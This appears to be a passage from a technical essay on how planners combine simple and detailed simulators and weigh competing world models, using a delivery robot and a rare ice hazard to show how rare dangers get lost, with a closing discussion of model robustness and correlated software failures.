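So far, each model has had its own part of the task. A planner can also use both to estimate a single number, such as the average duration of a trip. Peherstorfer and colleagues give an estimator for this. With one simple model, it is

ŝ = H(N_hi) + α [L(N_lo) − L(N_hi)].

H(N_hi) is the average result of N_hi detailed runs. L(N_hi) is the simple model's average on the same N_hi cases, and L(N_lo) is its average on a much larger set of N_lo cases that includes them. The weight α sets the size of the correction.

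Suppose 100 runs of model C give an average trip of 12 minutes. Model A gives an average of 10.5 minutes for the same 100 trips, but 10 minutes over 10,000 trips. The 100 trips were evidently about half a minute slower than usual. With α = 1, the estimate becomes 12 + (10 − 10.5), or 11.5 minutes. A is too fast by a minute and a half, but this doesn't affect the estimate, which uses only the difference between A's two averages. The estimator is unbiased because those averages have the same expected value, so the correction is zero on average.

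The gain depends on how closely the two models' results rise and fall together. Let ρ be the correlation between them, and let σ and σ_lo be the standard deviations of the detailed and simple results. The best weight is α = ρσ/σ_lo, and the variance of the estimate is then

Var(ŝ) = (σ² / N_hi) × [1 − (1 − N_hi/N_lo) ρ²].

The first factor is the variance from the detailed runs alone. With 100 detailed runs, 10,000 simple runs and ρ = 0.9, the bracket is 1 − 0.99 × 0.81, or 0.198. The variance therefore falls to about a fifth, the same as the robot would get from 505 detailed runs alone. If a run of C takes a minute and a run of A takes a hundredth of a second, the combined runs take under two hours of computing, while 505 runs of C would take more than eight.

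Peherstorfer and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed amount of computing time between the simple and detailed models. If a detailed run takes 100 times as long as a simple one and ρ = 0.9, the best mix is about 21 simple runs for each detailed one. By their formula, the simple model is worth using at that ratio of run times only if ρ exceeds about 0.2.

### How a crash drops out of the estimate

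Running A helps much less when the number to estimate is the average loss and most of that loss comes from rare crashes. Suppose C contains the same 1-in-1,000 ice patch as B, and everyday delays make the loss on a trip vary by about 5 units. The standard deviation of the loss is then about 3,160 units, almost all of it due to crashes. Even if A predicts the everyday delays perfectly, its correlation with C is only about 0.0016, and 10,000 runs of A reduce the variance by less than a thousandth of 1 per cent.

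The estimate is still unbiased, because it averages out at the correct figure of 100 units over many sets of runs. But the robot makes its decision after one set, and any one set gives an estimate far from that figure. The chance that 100 detailed runs contain no crash is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent, and in that case the robot estimates the loss from crashes at zero. Otherwise it estimates 1,000 units or more.

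Worse, the robot gets no warning, because it has to estimate ρ from the same 100 runs. If none of them contains a crash, A and C will agree closely on all of them, and the calculation will look most reliable when it has missed the hazard. The robot may find a correlation of 0.9, a small variance and a narrow margin of error, all of which are accurate for trips without ice.

There is a good remedy if someone suspects the cause. Suppose C produces crashes only in freezing weather, which affects 1 trip in 50, and 5 per cent of those trips end in a crash. The robot can run all 100 detailed simulations in freezing weather and divide the crash rate by 50 to estimate the overall rate. The chance of seeing no crash is then 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent instead of 90 per cent. This is a basic form of importance sampling, and Peherstorfer and colleagues describe versions that use a simple model to choose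 where to concentrate the detailed runs. Model B could serve this purpose because it includes ice, whereas model A would give the robot no reason to simulate cold days.

### Screening plans

Screening uses the simple model to choose which plans to run in the detailed model. The robot might rank 1,000 candidate plans with A, test the top 20 with C, and carry out only plans that pass. This helps only if the top 20 include a safe plan and C is run enough times to reveal the danger in unsafe ones.

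With the ice patch, both conditions can fail. Model A rates the detour 2 units worse, so if there are plenty of good plans on the fast route, all 20 surviving plans will use it. If C predicts the ice from the weather, all 20 are rejected and the robot has to start again, which is inconvenient but safe. If the crash is random in C and each plan is run five times, there is again a 90 per cent chance that none of the 100 runs shows a crash. The robot then takes the fast route because it appeared safe in its best model.

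This is worse than the problem with the estimator, which enough detailed runs would eventually correct. More runs here would show that the surviving plans are dangerous, but the detour would still be missing because the ranking came from a model without ice. The solution that adds the least computation is to screen with B, which needs only slightly more than A. The designer could also reserve a few of the 20 places for each type of route, so that C always compares the fast route with a detour.

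A planner can also choose which model to use for each simulation. *Online Planning in POMDPs with Self-Improving Simulators* (He, Suau and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that starts with a slow, accurate simulator and trains a fast approximation of part of it during use. The planner estimates the approximation's error in the current situation and returns to the slow simulator when the error is too large. One reason for this approach is that replacing the slow simulator completely can lead to poor plans in some situations, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones.

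Their measure of error is less useful for rare events because it is an average over simulated steps. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the true chance of ice is 1 in 1,000 and the approximation puts it at 1 in a million, the divergence is about 0.006. Predicting a 55 per cent chance of heads for a fair coin gives about 0.005. An error that could lead to a loss of 100,000 units for the robot therefore counts about as much as a slight misjudgement about a traffic light.

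Some methods use the simple model only to choose a starting point. In *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design*, Lau, Srivastava and Bopardikar (2023) tune a controller by testing settings on a real system. They prove that, with high probability, the search never tries a setting whose cost exceeds a safety limit, provided the first setting is safe. In the version with two models, the first setting is the one that performs best in the simple model. If that setting is unsafe on the real system, the guarantee does not apply.

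### Searching for failures with several simulators

Testers can divide the work in the same way during falsification, the search for situations in which a controller fails. Each scenario has adjustable conditions, such as the starting speeds of nearby cars, and each run returns a safety margin that is negative if the controller broke a rule. The tester wants to find negative margins with as little computing as possible.

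Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, search with a simple and a detailed simulator together. They assume that

detailed margin = η × simple margin + gap,

where η is a constant and the gap is an unknown smooth function of the conditions. After each run, the program updates its estimates of both margins. It then selects the scenario and simulator that promise the most information about the worst case per unit of cost. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, this reduced the number of detailed runs by up to 20 per cent. The researchers had simply assumed that a detailed run cost five times as much as a simple one.

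In *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024), Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri estimated each simulator's computation from measured running times, added a third simulator of medium fidelity and tested five tasks. They ran one mixed search with two simulators and another with three, and compared the average computation needed to find one genuine failure with that of searching on the detailed simulator alone. The table gives the savings from the better and the worse of the two mixed searches.

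| Task | Cost of a detailed run relative to the simplest | Saving, better mixed search | Saving, worse mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 20.8 | 49.5% | 32.4% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 4.5 | 69% | 65% |
| Highway driving | 14.5 | 26% | 18% |
| Merging traffic | 2.6 | 58% | 2.7% |
| Roundabout | 27.2 | 70% | 61% |

These savings are useful, but they vary a lot and don't depend only on how much less computation the simpler simulators need. Mixed searches also raised fewer false alarms than searches on the simpler simulators alone. In the pole task, the share of reported failures that were genuine was about 26 per cent higher.

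For rare hazards, it matters more that the detailed simulator alone found more genuine failures than either mixed search in four of the five tasks when every search had 200 runs. The advantage of mixed search is that it takes less computation per failure. In the highway task, the search with two simulators used the detailed one for only about 21 of its 200 runs. If a failure occurs only in the detailed simulator and only under a narrow range of conditions, 21 runs can easily miss it, and the assumption that the gap between the simulators varies smoothly does nothing to direct the search there. A tester who wants many examples of failure should probably mix simulators, but one who is worried about a particular rare failure should reserve some detailed runs for the conditions that might cause it.

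### Reinforcement learning with scarce detailed data

Training an agent takes many more runs than testing it, so training benefits more from runs that need little computation. A common method estimates the policy gradient, which is how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would affect the average reward, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. With only a few detailed runs, this estimate can be too noisy to learn from.

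*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) applies the two-model estimator to the gradient. A small amount of detailed data keeps the estimate unbiased, and a large amount of simple data reduces the noise. In simulated robot tasks, the method performed better than the alternatives when the simple data were misleading. It could work even when the two simulators had opposing rewards, because the variance formula contains ρ². A strong negative correlation therefore reduces the noise as much as an equally strong positive one, with a negative weight α.

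The 2025 version used a basic learning algorithm. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm for training robots. To keep the correlation high, they repeatedly restart the simple simulator from states that the detailed run has reached and use the same random numbers in both. This can introduce some bias, which they accept in exchange for a higher correlation. They also check that the correlation is distinguishable from zero and that the correction reduces the variance in the sample. If either check fails, the agent learns from the detailed data alone. Versions without these checks increased the variance in most training rounds, sometimes more than a thousandfold.

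The hardest task was a simulated humanoid walking over rough ground. When detailed data were scarcest, the method did as well on this task as ordinary training with 16 times as much detailed data. It did better than training on detailed data alone in 14 of 16 combinations of task and data budget, and was never clearly worse. Methods that rely more on the simple data gained more on a four-legged robot, where skills learned in the simple simulator carried over easily. On the humanoid, some of those methods did no better than training on detailed data alone, or did worse.

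Liu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to pick up a cube, using a simulator as the simple model. The arm's success rate was 40 per cent at the start. After 80 rounds of four attempts each, it rose to 91.7 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for training on the real attempts alone. Each method had only three training runs, but every run with the simulator did better than every run without it.

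All these methods assume a fixed order from simple to detailed. Agrawal and McComb (2024) point out in *Adaptive Learning of Design Strategies over Non-Hierarchical Multi-Fidelity Models via Policy Alignment* that a simple model's errors vary from one region to another. A model of smooth airflow can be good for one aircraft shape and bad for another that causes turbulence. They train a separate agent on each model and use a simple model only where its agent would change the design in roughly the same direction as the detailed model's agent. The required agreement becomes stricter as training goes on. On a drone design problem, this led to good designs by a more direct path than a fixed order of models. The method would suit model A, which is adequate in July and dangerous in January. But until the detailed model's agent has encountered ice in training, both agents will choose the fast route,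 and their agreement will support using A.

The robot arm's 320 real attempts were enough to correct the simulator's everyday errors, such as differences in friction and grasp timing, but not its rare ones. If 1 attempt in 1,000 broke the arm, there would be a 73 per cent chance that the arm never broke during training. In that case, the gradient would not reflect the danger unless the simulator already included it.

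## Whether rare hazards survive when models are weighed by evidence

A simulator that includes ice protects the delivery robot only while the robot keeps using it. Every trip without a crash counts against model B, which contains the ice patch, and in favour of model A, which does not. A robot that discards models for lack of evidence may therefore discard B before the first frost. The designer's choices before the robot sets out strongly affect how soon this happens.

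### From weights to routes

In its strict form, the nested-model rule of Occam's window is unusable for safety. If A and B start at equal weight and an operator drives the robot along the fast route once without a crash, the rule discards B. It does so because A is nested inside B and now has slightly more weight, and the rule requires no margin. B still had 49.97 per cent of the weight when it was discarded, and the expected loss on the fast route was about 50 units, against 2 for the detour. The same happens to any model that adds an unobserved hazard to a simpler model with equal prior weight, because the simpler model gives a higher probability to a trip on which the hazard does not appear.

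The 1/20 rule is slower. After n quiet trips, B's weight is 0.999^n times A's, and this ratio first falls below 1/20 at trip 2,995.

As in the earlier calculation, after 3,000 trips a robot that averages over all its models still expects to lose about 4.7 units on the fast route, and it takes the detour until about trip 3,890. A worst-case planner takes the detour as long as B is in its set, so its route depends entirely on the rule for dropping models, whether that is the 1/20 rule or one of the α and β rules.

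Between trips 2,995 and 3,890, a robot that averages only over the models that survive the 1/20 rule takes a route that full averaging would reject. In the example of 2,000 robots in 2,000 towns, half of them icy, about 50 robots in icy towns have not crashed by trip 2,995. If they and the 1,000 robots in ice-free towns stay on the fast route for another 895 trips, about 30 of the 50 crash, which costs 3.0 million units. The whole group saves about 1.8 million units by avoiding detours, so dropping B early loses more than a million units overall.

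### How much rests on the prior

So far B has had a fixed crash rate of 0.001. A designer who doesn't know the rate might instead spread the prior evenly between 0 and 1. The probability of n trips without a crash under B is then the average of (1 − p)^n over all crash rates p, which is 1/(n + 1). The 1/20 rule now drops B after 20 trips. After 3,000 trips, B's weight and its average crash rate are both 1/3,002, so the expected loss is 100,000/3,002², or about 0.01 units.

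The even spread is a strong assumption about ice. It gives a probability of one half to ice that causes a crash on more than half of trips, and only 0.1 per cent to ice that causes a crash on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000. A few trips without a crash are strong evidence against ice that causes frequent crashes, and the rare kind is discounted too because both share a single weight. If the designer instead spreads the prior evenly between 0 and 0.002, the average rate is again 0.001, but the result is very different.

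| Prior on B's crash rate | 1/20 rule drops B after | Expected loss after 3,000 trips | Averaging robot takes the fast route after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.001 | 2,995 trips | 4.7 units | 3,890 trips |
| Even between 0 and 0.002 | about 10,000 trips | 4.7 units | about 4,750 trips |
| Even between 0 and 1 | 20 trips | 0.01 units | 222 trips |

Being unsure of the rate does little harm as long as the range is sensible. The 1/20 rule is much more sensitive to the prior than the averaging robot's choice of route is, and it can drop B too early or keep it too long. With the widest prior, the rule drops B when the expected loss is still 207 units a trip, a hundred times the loss from taking the detour. With the prior that stops at 0.002, the rule keeps B for about 5,000 trips after B would have stopped affecting an averaging robot's route, and a worst-case planner would take the detour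 on every one of those trips.

The prior weight of B as a whole also affects when the averaging robot changes route. Each tenfold change in the prior odds moves the switch by about 2,300 trips. If B starts at 1 per cent instead of 50, the expected loss is 1 unit before any trip, and the robot takes the fast route from the start.

Strong and Smith defend dropping weak models partly because priors are hard to set. Analysts may lack the time or expertise to give each implausible model a suitably small prior. If many poor models start with equal weight, they can obscure the result until a very large amount of data has arrived. This concern is fair for a set of thousands of statistical models, but a designer with three models of a street has time to look up how often delivery vehicles crash on ice and use that to set the priors.

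### When dropping the hazard is right

Dropping B is ordinary learning if the quiet trips could have revealed the ice and the robot waits until the expected loss is smaller than the loss from taking the precaution. At trip 3,890, about 20 robots in icy towns have not yet crashed, and nearly all of them will crash within the next 3,000 trips if they take the fast route. Those crashes lose about 2 million units, while the robots in ice-free towns save 6 million. The 20 robots made the right choice given their evidence, even though they were wrong about their towns.

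Discounting the ice is an error if the trips could not have revealed it. In the earlier case, 1 trip in 50 is in freezing weather, and crashes occur only on those trips, at a rate of 5 per cent. If B accounts for the weather, 3,000 summer trips leave its weight at 50 per cent. If 60 of the 3,000 trips are in freezing weather, its weight falls to about 4.4 per cent, close to the earlier figure. But the expected loss is zero on a warm day and about 220 units on a freezing one. The robot can therefore take the fast route in summer and the detour in winter, and it needs about 153 crash-free trips in freezing weather before it should change its winter route.

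Adding a little detail to the hazard model therefore helps more here than loosening the threshold. The crude version of B spreads the danger over the whole year, so harmless trips count as evidence against it.

Keeping a model at a very low weight is also different from deleting it. If the robot keeps B, even at a weight of one in a billion, a single crash moves all the weight to B, because the other model gives a crash zero probability. If the robot has deleted B, it cannot update on the crash, because Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero.

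A much higher threshold reduces the risk of deleting a model too soon. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes an agent that commits to one model when the log odds in its favour pass a threshold. It discusses a threshold of 16, or odds of about 9 million to 1, which the delivery robot would reach after about 16,000 quiet trips. According to the paper, the agent could still "jump to premature conclusions", but this should be rare. The paper also suggests multiplying the chosen model's counts of past observations by a number such as 512, to stop the agent from seeking novelty. That seems unwise where a hazard may be seasonal, because later evidence would then have to outweigh the inflated counts.

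### A floor under every weight

The simplest protection is to give every model a minimum weight. *Switching and Data Injection Attacks on Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) does this for a system that has to work out how an attacker is interfering with it. The paper uses a heuristic lower bound so that no hypothesis about the attack is ruled out, in case the attacker changes strategy.

Lu and Zhang (2019), in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert*, give a formal version. An "expert" in this literature is any source of predictions or advice, such as a world model. After each update, their algorithm chooses the weights closest to the updated ones among all those that give every expert at least

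S / (T K),

where K is the number of experts, T is the number of rounds and S is the number of stretches during which a single expert is best. For two models, 10,000 trips and one change in the weather, the floor is 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent.

At that weight B adds only 0.01 units to the expected loss on the fast route, so the floor doesn't change the robot's choice while the record shows no incidents. A floor above 2 per cent would change it, but then the robot would always take the detour, even after a million trips without incident. A low floor does provide a faster recovery when conditions change.

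Suppose B also predicts a small skid on 1 trip in 20, and A predicts one on 1 trip in 1,000. Counting only the evidence from skids, each trip without one multiplies B's odds by about 0.95, and each skid multiplies them by 50. After 1,000 summer trips with no skid, the odds on B are below 1 in 10²¹. If ice then forms, the robot needs about 314 trips of typical evidence before B's probability returns to 2 per cent, and it has a 27 per cent chance of crashing in that time. With the floor of 0.01 per cent, it needs about 36 trips and has a 3.5 per cent chance of crashing.

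### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, assume that the best expert changes from time to time. Their method keeps one weight per expert and takes little more computation than ordinary updating. With n experts, ℓ trials and k changes of the best expert, its additional loss over the best sequence of experts is at most on the order of k log n + k log(ℓ/k).

Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, explain the rule as two steps. The first is an update that, for the log score, is exactly Bayes' rule. In the second, every expert gives up a small fraction ε of its weight, and the algorithm shares out the total equally:

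new weight = (1 − ε) × posterior weight + ε / n.

This is Bayesian averaging when ε = 0, as *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) points out, and the weights never change when ε = 1. For any ε above zero, each of the n experts keeps a weight of at least ε/n, a guarantee that *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) uses when combining investment strategies.

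The guarantee understates the effect on a rare hazard. With two models and ε = 0.0001, B can never fall below 0.005 per cent. But a quiet trip takes away only about a thousandth of B's weight, and sharing replaces a good part of that. The losses and gains balance when B's weight, w, satisfies

ε (1/2 − w) ≈ 0.001 × w (1 − w),

which puts B at about 4.8 per cent, roughly where it stood after 3,000 quiet trips without sharing. The robot takes the detour indefinitely. With ε = 0.001, B settles at 29 per cent. Only if ε is below about 0.00004, or one change in 24,000 trips, does the robot ever take the fast route.

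Fixed share is therefore more a belief about the world than a safety margin. It amounts to Bayesian updating for a road that can switch between A and B, with probability ε of a fresh draw on each trip. If ice does come and go, the belief is right and permanent caution may be justified, but the robot wastes 2 units a trip for as long as it runs if the town never has ice.

The drawback is much smaller if the hazard gives warning signs. In the example with skids, sharing at ε = 0.0001 lets B's weight fall to about 0.1 per cent during a summer without skids, so the robot takes the fast route. When the ice arrives, the robot needs about 20 trips of typical evidence to return to the detour. Combining a small ε with warning signs looks better than a high floor, because the robot takes the detour only when there is some sign of danger.

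Bousquet and Warmuth tested sharing on artificial data with 20,000 experts, where the best expert changed every 200 trials. Plain updating learned the first good expert and then got stuck with it. Fixed share made extra errors at each change but recovered every time. They also tried a version that distributes the shared weight according to a mixture of past posteriors instead of equally. It recovered faster when an earlier expert became best again, which makes it attractive for hazards that return every winter.

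The method failed when one expert was best for 200 trials at a time and another for only 50. The short spells ended before the second expert's weight had recovered, and fixed share did worse than plain updating. The version with a memory of past posteriors worked after about five short spells, but a robot might not survive five cold snaps. The good experts in these experiments also did much better on every trial, whereas B does better than A only when there is a crash.

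The theoretical guarantees also give no assurance about a rare large error, though they are useful for frequent small ones. Suppose each model recommends a route, and the robot's loss is scaled so that a crash counts as 1. For two experts, 10,000 trips and one change, Lu and Zhang's basic bound allows an excess loss equivalent to about 860 crashes. Ice that causes a crash on 1 trip in 1,000 would cause only about ten crashes over those trips, well within the bound. A sharper bound, for another algorithm in their paper, lowers the figure to about 40, which is still more than ten.

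### Bringing dropped models back

Onorante and Raftery designed their dynamic Occam's window so that it can "resurrect" models it has dropped. It goes through four steps each time new data arrive.

1. It forecasts with the current models, in proportion to their weights.
2. It expands the set by adding every neighbour of a current model, meaning every model that has one explanatory variable more or fewer.
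3. It recalculates all the weights in the expanded set from the new observation and the earlier record.
4. It drops the models whose weight is below a fixed fraction of the best model's.

A and B differ by one mechanism, so B would return to the set for reassessment on every trip, and a crash would restore it at once. But the robot plans its route in the first step, with the reduced set, so B would be restored only after the crash it could have predicted.

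The robot could plan with the expanded set instead. When Onorante and Raftery did this with their euro-area growth forecasts for 2003 to 2014, accuracy was almost the same as with the reduced set. The mean absolute error was about 0.33 percentage points, compared with 0.67 for a forecast of no change. The forecasts fell slightly short in the trough of the 2008–2009 recession but recovered immediately. The researchers suspect that new variables had become relevant during the crisis, which is a reason to keep neighbouring models available. The test provides little evidence about crashes, but it suggests that a larger set need not make everyday predictions less accurate.

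Onorante and Raftery also make old evidence count for less. After each update they raise every weight to the power 0.99, called the forgetting factor, and rescale. This gives the method an effective memory of about 100 observations, which covers 25 years of their quarterly data but only ten days for a robot that makes ten trips a day. With that factor, B's weight would never fall below about 47.5 per cent, and the robot would always take the detour. It would switch to the fast route only if the forgetting factor were above about 0.9997.

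The method assumes that the initial set is valid and that the relevant models at one time are close to those just before. Both assumptions can fail for accidents with several causes. If the robot crashes only when ice and worn brakes coincide, the right model is two steps from A. A model that adds only ice or only worn brakes would explain nothing in the record, so both intermediate models may drop out before the search can reach the right one.

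### Keeping a model because it changes the plan

Under all these rules, whether a model stays in the set depends only on how well, or how recently, it has predicted. Under retention by consequence, the robot instead keeps a model if removing it would change the chosen action. B stays until trip 3,890, when removing it no longer affects the route. If a crash would be worse, B stays longer, without any change to a threshold.

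In *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, Thrun, Langford and Verma argued for something similar in robotics. A particle filter represents a robot's beliefs about its situation with a limited number of samples, or particles, each a possible state. Normally, more probable states get more particles. The paper gives the example of an engine failure on the Space Shuttle, which is so improbable that an ordinary filter may not track it, even though missing it could end the mission.

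A rare hazard can be lost even when nobody has decided to drop it. Dearden, Willeke and colleagues (2004) describe this problem in *Real-time Fault Detection and Situational Awareness for Rovers*, from work for NASA on Mars rovers. A rover's computer can handle few samples, and if none lands in a fault state, the filter that uses them to estimate the rover's condition treats that fault as impossible. A state with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of receiving none of 1,000 samples.

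Thrun and colleagues allocate samples in proportion to

risk × posterior probability,

where the risk of a state is the extra cost the robot can expect if it loses track of that state. They calculate the risk by assuming that a robot which has lost track chooses actions somewhere between random and the worst possible.

For the delivery robot, overlooking B when it is true loses 98 units a trip, compared with 2 for A. After 3,000 quiet trips, B would therefore receive about 71 per cent of the samples despite having 4.7 per cent of the weight. Its share would fall to half at trip 3,890, when the best route also changes. These shares are for allocating computing time, so the robot has to divide out the risk before it uses the samples as probabilities.

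Thrun and colleagues tested the filter on data from a robot in a home for elderly people, where some areas were off limits because the robot might have hurt someone there. They in effect moved the robot to an unknown place and used a simple planner that treated the most likely position as correct. The average number of boundary violations fell from 96 to 57, with almost no extra computing. In a second test, on wheel faults in a rover, the filter made almost no errors with 1,000 or more samples, while an ordinary filter still made some with 100,000. The rover data were simulated and the researchers tuned the losses by hand, so the results show that the method works when someone already knows which faults matter.

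Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, extend the argument to what a world model should represent. When a car turns left across traffic, the most likely future is a clear crossing, but whether it is acceptable to accelerate may depend on a pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle. They call this a likelihood-risk mismatch. A model trained mainly to predict likely or realistic futures may leave out the details that would reveal the pedestrian, and later risk calculations can't reliably restore them. They also argue that multiplying probability by severity isn't enough, because two dangers with the same score may leave the car with very different chances of recovery.

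Their test for whether a possible future, or branch, matters is to compare the decision with and without it, holding the task, candidate actions, planning horizon and safety requirements fixed. A credible branch is consequential if including it changes the ranking of the actions, whether an action is acceptable, or how much evidence the agent needs before acting. Ma and colleagues add that the test must specify how to reassign the removed branch's probability.

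Whether a model counts as consequential can depend on which model receives its weight when the robot removes it. Suppose A has 97 per cent of the weight, B has 1.5 per cent, and D, a model in which a loose paving slab causes crashes on the fast route at the same rate as in B, has the other 1.5 per cent. B and D make the expected loss 3 units, so the robot takes the detour. If it removes B and gives B's weight to A, the loss falls to 1.5 units and the route changes, so B is consequential. If it gives B's weight to D instead, the loss stays at 3 units and B appears not to matter.

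Two hazards can also make each other seem irrelevant to the decision. If B and D have 5 per cent each, removing either one leaves an expected loss of about 5 units, and the robot still takes the detour. If it tested each against the full set and then dropped every model that made no difference, it would lose both and take the fast route. It has to remove models one at a time and repeat the test after each removal.

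The test has to cover future decisions as well, because B makes no difference in July and a robot that tested it only then would delete it before winter. The designer can run the test over all the conditions the robot may meet, though this takes more computing and someone has to list the conditions.

Deciding which hazards are credible is the harder problem. A model with a weight of one in a billion can change the robot's route if it predicts a loss of 10 billion units. Ma and colleagues warn that a system can become paralysed by endless lists of hazards, and they want each branch to be supported by current observations, calibrated uncertainty, relevant past experience or limited variations on what the system knows. They don't specify how much support is enough, and they propose a research direction without testing it in experiments. Judging whether an unobserved hazard is credible again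 requires choosing a prior for it.

The table compares the rules for a robot that initially gives models A and B equal weight. B's crash rate is fixed at 0.001, and a crash counts as a loss of 100,000 units. Under each rule, the robot averages over the models that remain.

| Rule | Quiet trips before the robot takes the fast route |
|---|---|
| Nested-model rule | 1 |
| 1/20 rule | 2,995 |
| No dropping | 3,890 |
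| Floor of 0.01 per cent | 3,890 |
| Floor above 2 per cent | Never |
| Fixed share, ε = 0.00001 | About 4,200 |
| Fixed share, ε = 0.0001 | Never |
| Forgetting factor of 0.99 | Never |
| Retention by consequence | 3,890 |

With only two or three models, the robot has little reason to drop any unless one is very slow. It can average over all of them and share a small amount of weight among them if conditions change. Retaining models by consequence is most useful when there are too many to keep and the designer has to choose which ones get computing time.

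### Hazards that no model contains

None of these methods helps with fallen power lines, which models A, B and C all omit. A floor protects only the models in the set, and fixed share only moves weight between them. Dynamic Occam's window builds new models only from a list of known variables, and the robot can't test the effect of removing a model it never had. Ma and colleagues write that better calibration cannot recover a hazard outside the hypotheses that the model represents.

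A designer could reserve some weight for a "something else" model, but that model also has to make predictions. If it gives both routes the same chance of an unknown accident, it adds the same loss to each and doesn't change the choice. If the chance shrinks as the robot gains experience of a route, the model makes the fast route, with 3,000 uneventful trips, look safer than a detour the robot has hardly used.

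Sometimes the agent can at least notice that all its models have failed. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) describes a system that tests its observations against a list of known faults. If the test rejects every fault, the algorithm resets them to equal probability and continues before concluding that the true fault is missing from the list. The rejections may instead be due to chance or to control inputs too weak to reveal the fault. This is sensible for a fault that develops slowly, but a hazard such as a power line may give no sign until the robot touches it.

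Ma and colleagues want the world model to expose its limits, so that a separate safety filter can check whether its assumptions still hold. Before an irreversible action, an agent that is unsure about something critical should look again, wait or use a backup plan. They also suggest that language models could propose hazards for the world model to examine, though the probability of each hazard would still have to come from observations or calibrated predictions. The robot can't weigh the risk of power lines until someone has thought of them, but if someone adds a power-line model after 3,000 quiet trips, the robot can use the old record to calculate the weight that model would have had by now. With a crash rate of 1 in 1,000 and the same prior weight as A and B, that is about 4.5 per cent, more than enough to justify the detour.

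## Whether models of differing complexity fail in different ways

The delivery robot's three models differ substantially in complexity, and all of them predict that the detour is safe. Their agreement is not strong evidence, because all three omit fallen power lines and would give the same answer if a line lay across the detour. A set of models protects against a hazard only if at least one of them is right about it when the others are wrong, so differences in complexity don't help when every model omits the same hazard.

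### Agreement among false models

Biologists have argued about this since the 1960s. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, pointed out that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore use simplified models that are partly false, and a result may come from the simplifications instead of the biology. Levins proposed using several models for each problem that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

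The same paper gives an example of two models that agree misleadingly. Both imply that a species that reproduces faster has a smaller average population. One is the standard equation for growth towards a limit, and the other describes many predators and prey with no such limit. But in both models, a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, an unintended effect that may not occur in real animals. Adding a term for outside predators to the first model can reverse the result.

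In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to the whole method. Weisberg (2005) reports their argument in *Robustness Analysis*. A result that every model implies must be true if we know that at least one of the models is true. Their agreement is no evidence for the result if we know that all the models are false or don't know whether any is true, and biologists are nearly always in this second position. Orzack and Sober also complained that comparing models involves no new data.

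Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that a useful model is partly true and partly false. Write C for the core that all the models share, V₁, V₂ and so on for the parts that vary, and R for the result. If C implies R together with each of the variable parts, then

C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) implies R.

If the variable parts cover every admissible alternative, C alone implies R. If they cover a wide range of alternatives but not all of them, we can still be more confident that R follows from C. Scientists use observation to choose the core and to test its predictions.

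This is a good answer, but it helps less with safety than it seems to. Agreement shows that the result follows from the core, but the core may still be false. Weisberg, who defends the method, accepts that its conclusions are conditional and that someone must check whether the shared structure exists in the real system. For the robot, the core includes the assumption that nothing electrical is lying in the road, and replacing A's constant grip with C's calculated grip does not test that assumption.

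*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) explains why agreement among models feels more convincing than it should. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person on them almost certainly weighs 300 pounds, because that weight causes the readings. A fact has no such causal link to the models that predict it, so when several false models agree, the truth of their conclusion doesn't by itself explain why. Stegenga and Menon likewise argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that evidence from different methods or assumptions need not be statistically independent.

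Jackson and colleagues nevertheless recommend something close to Levins's method for the risks of AI, arguing that confidence should rise when models with different assumptions reach similar estimates. That seems right if the models would have disagreed had the estimate been wrong, which is worth checking for any set of models before relying on their agreement.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

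Software engineers have measured how often separate attempts at one problem go wrong together. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about 3 times in a million runs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether the failures are independent.

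Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

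The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about 100 standard deviations above the roughly 127 expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

In their figures, the average program failed on 702 of the million cases. In a group of three programs picked at random, two or more failed together on about 37 cases, compared with about 1 if failures had been independent. Voting would therefore still have cut failures by a factor of at least 19, a worthwhile gain but far less than the factor of about 640 expected if failures were independent.

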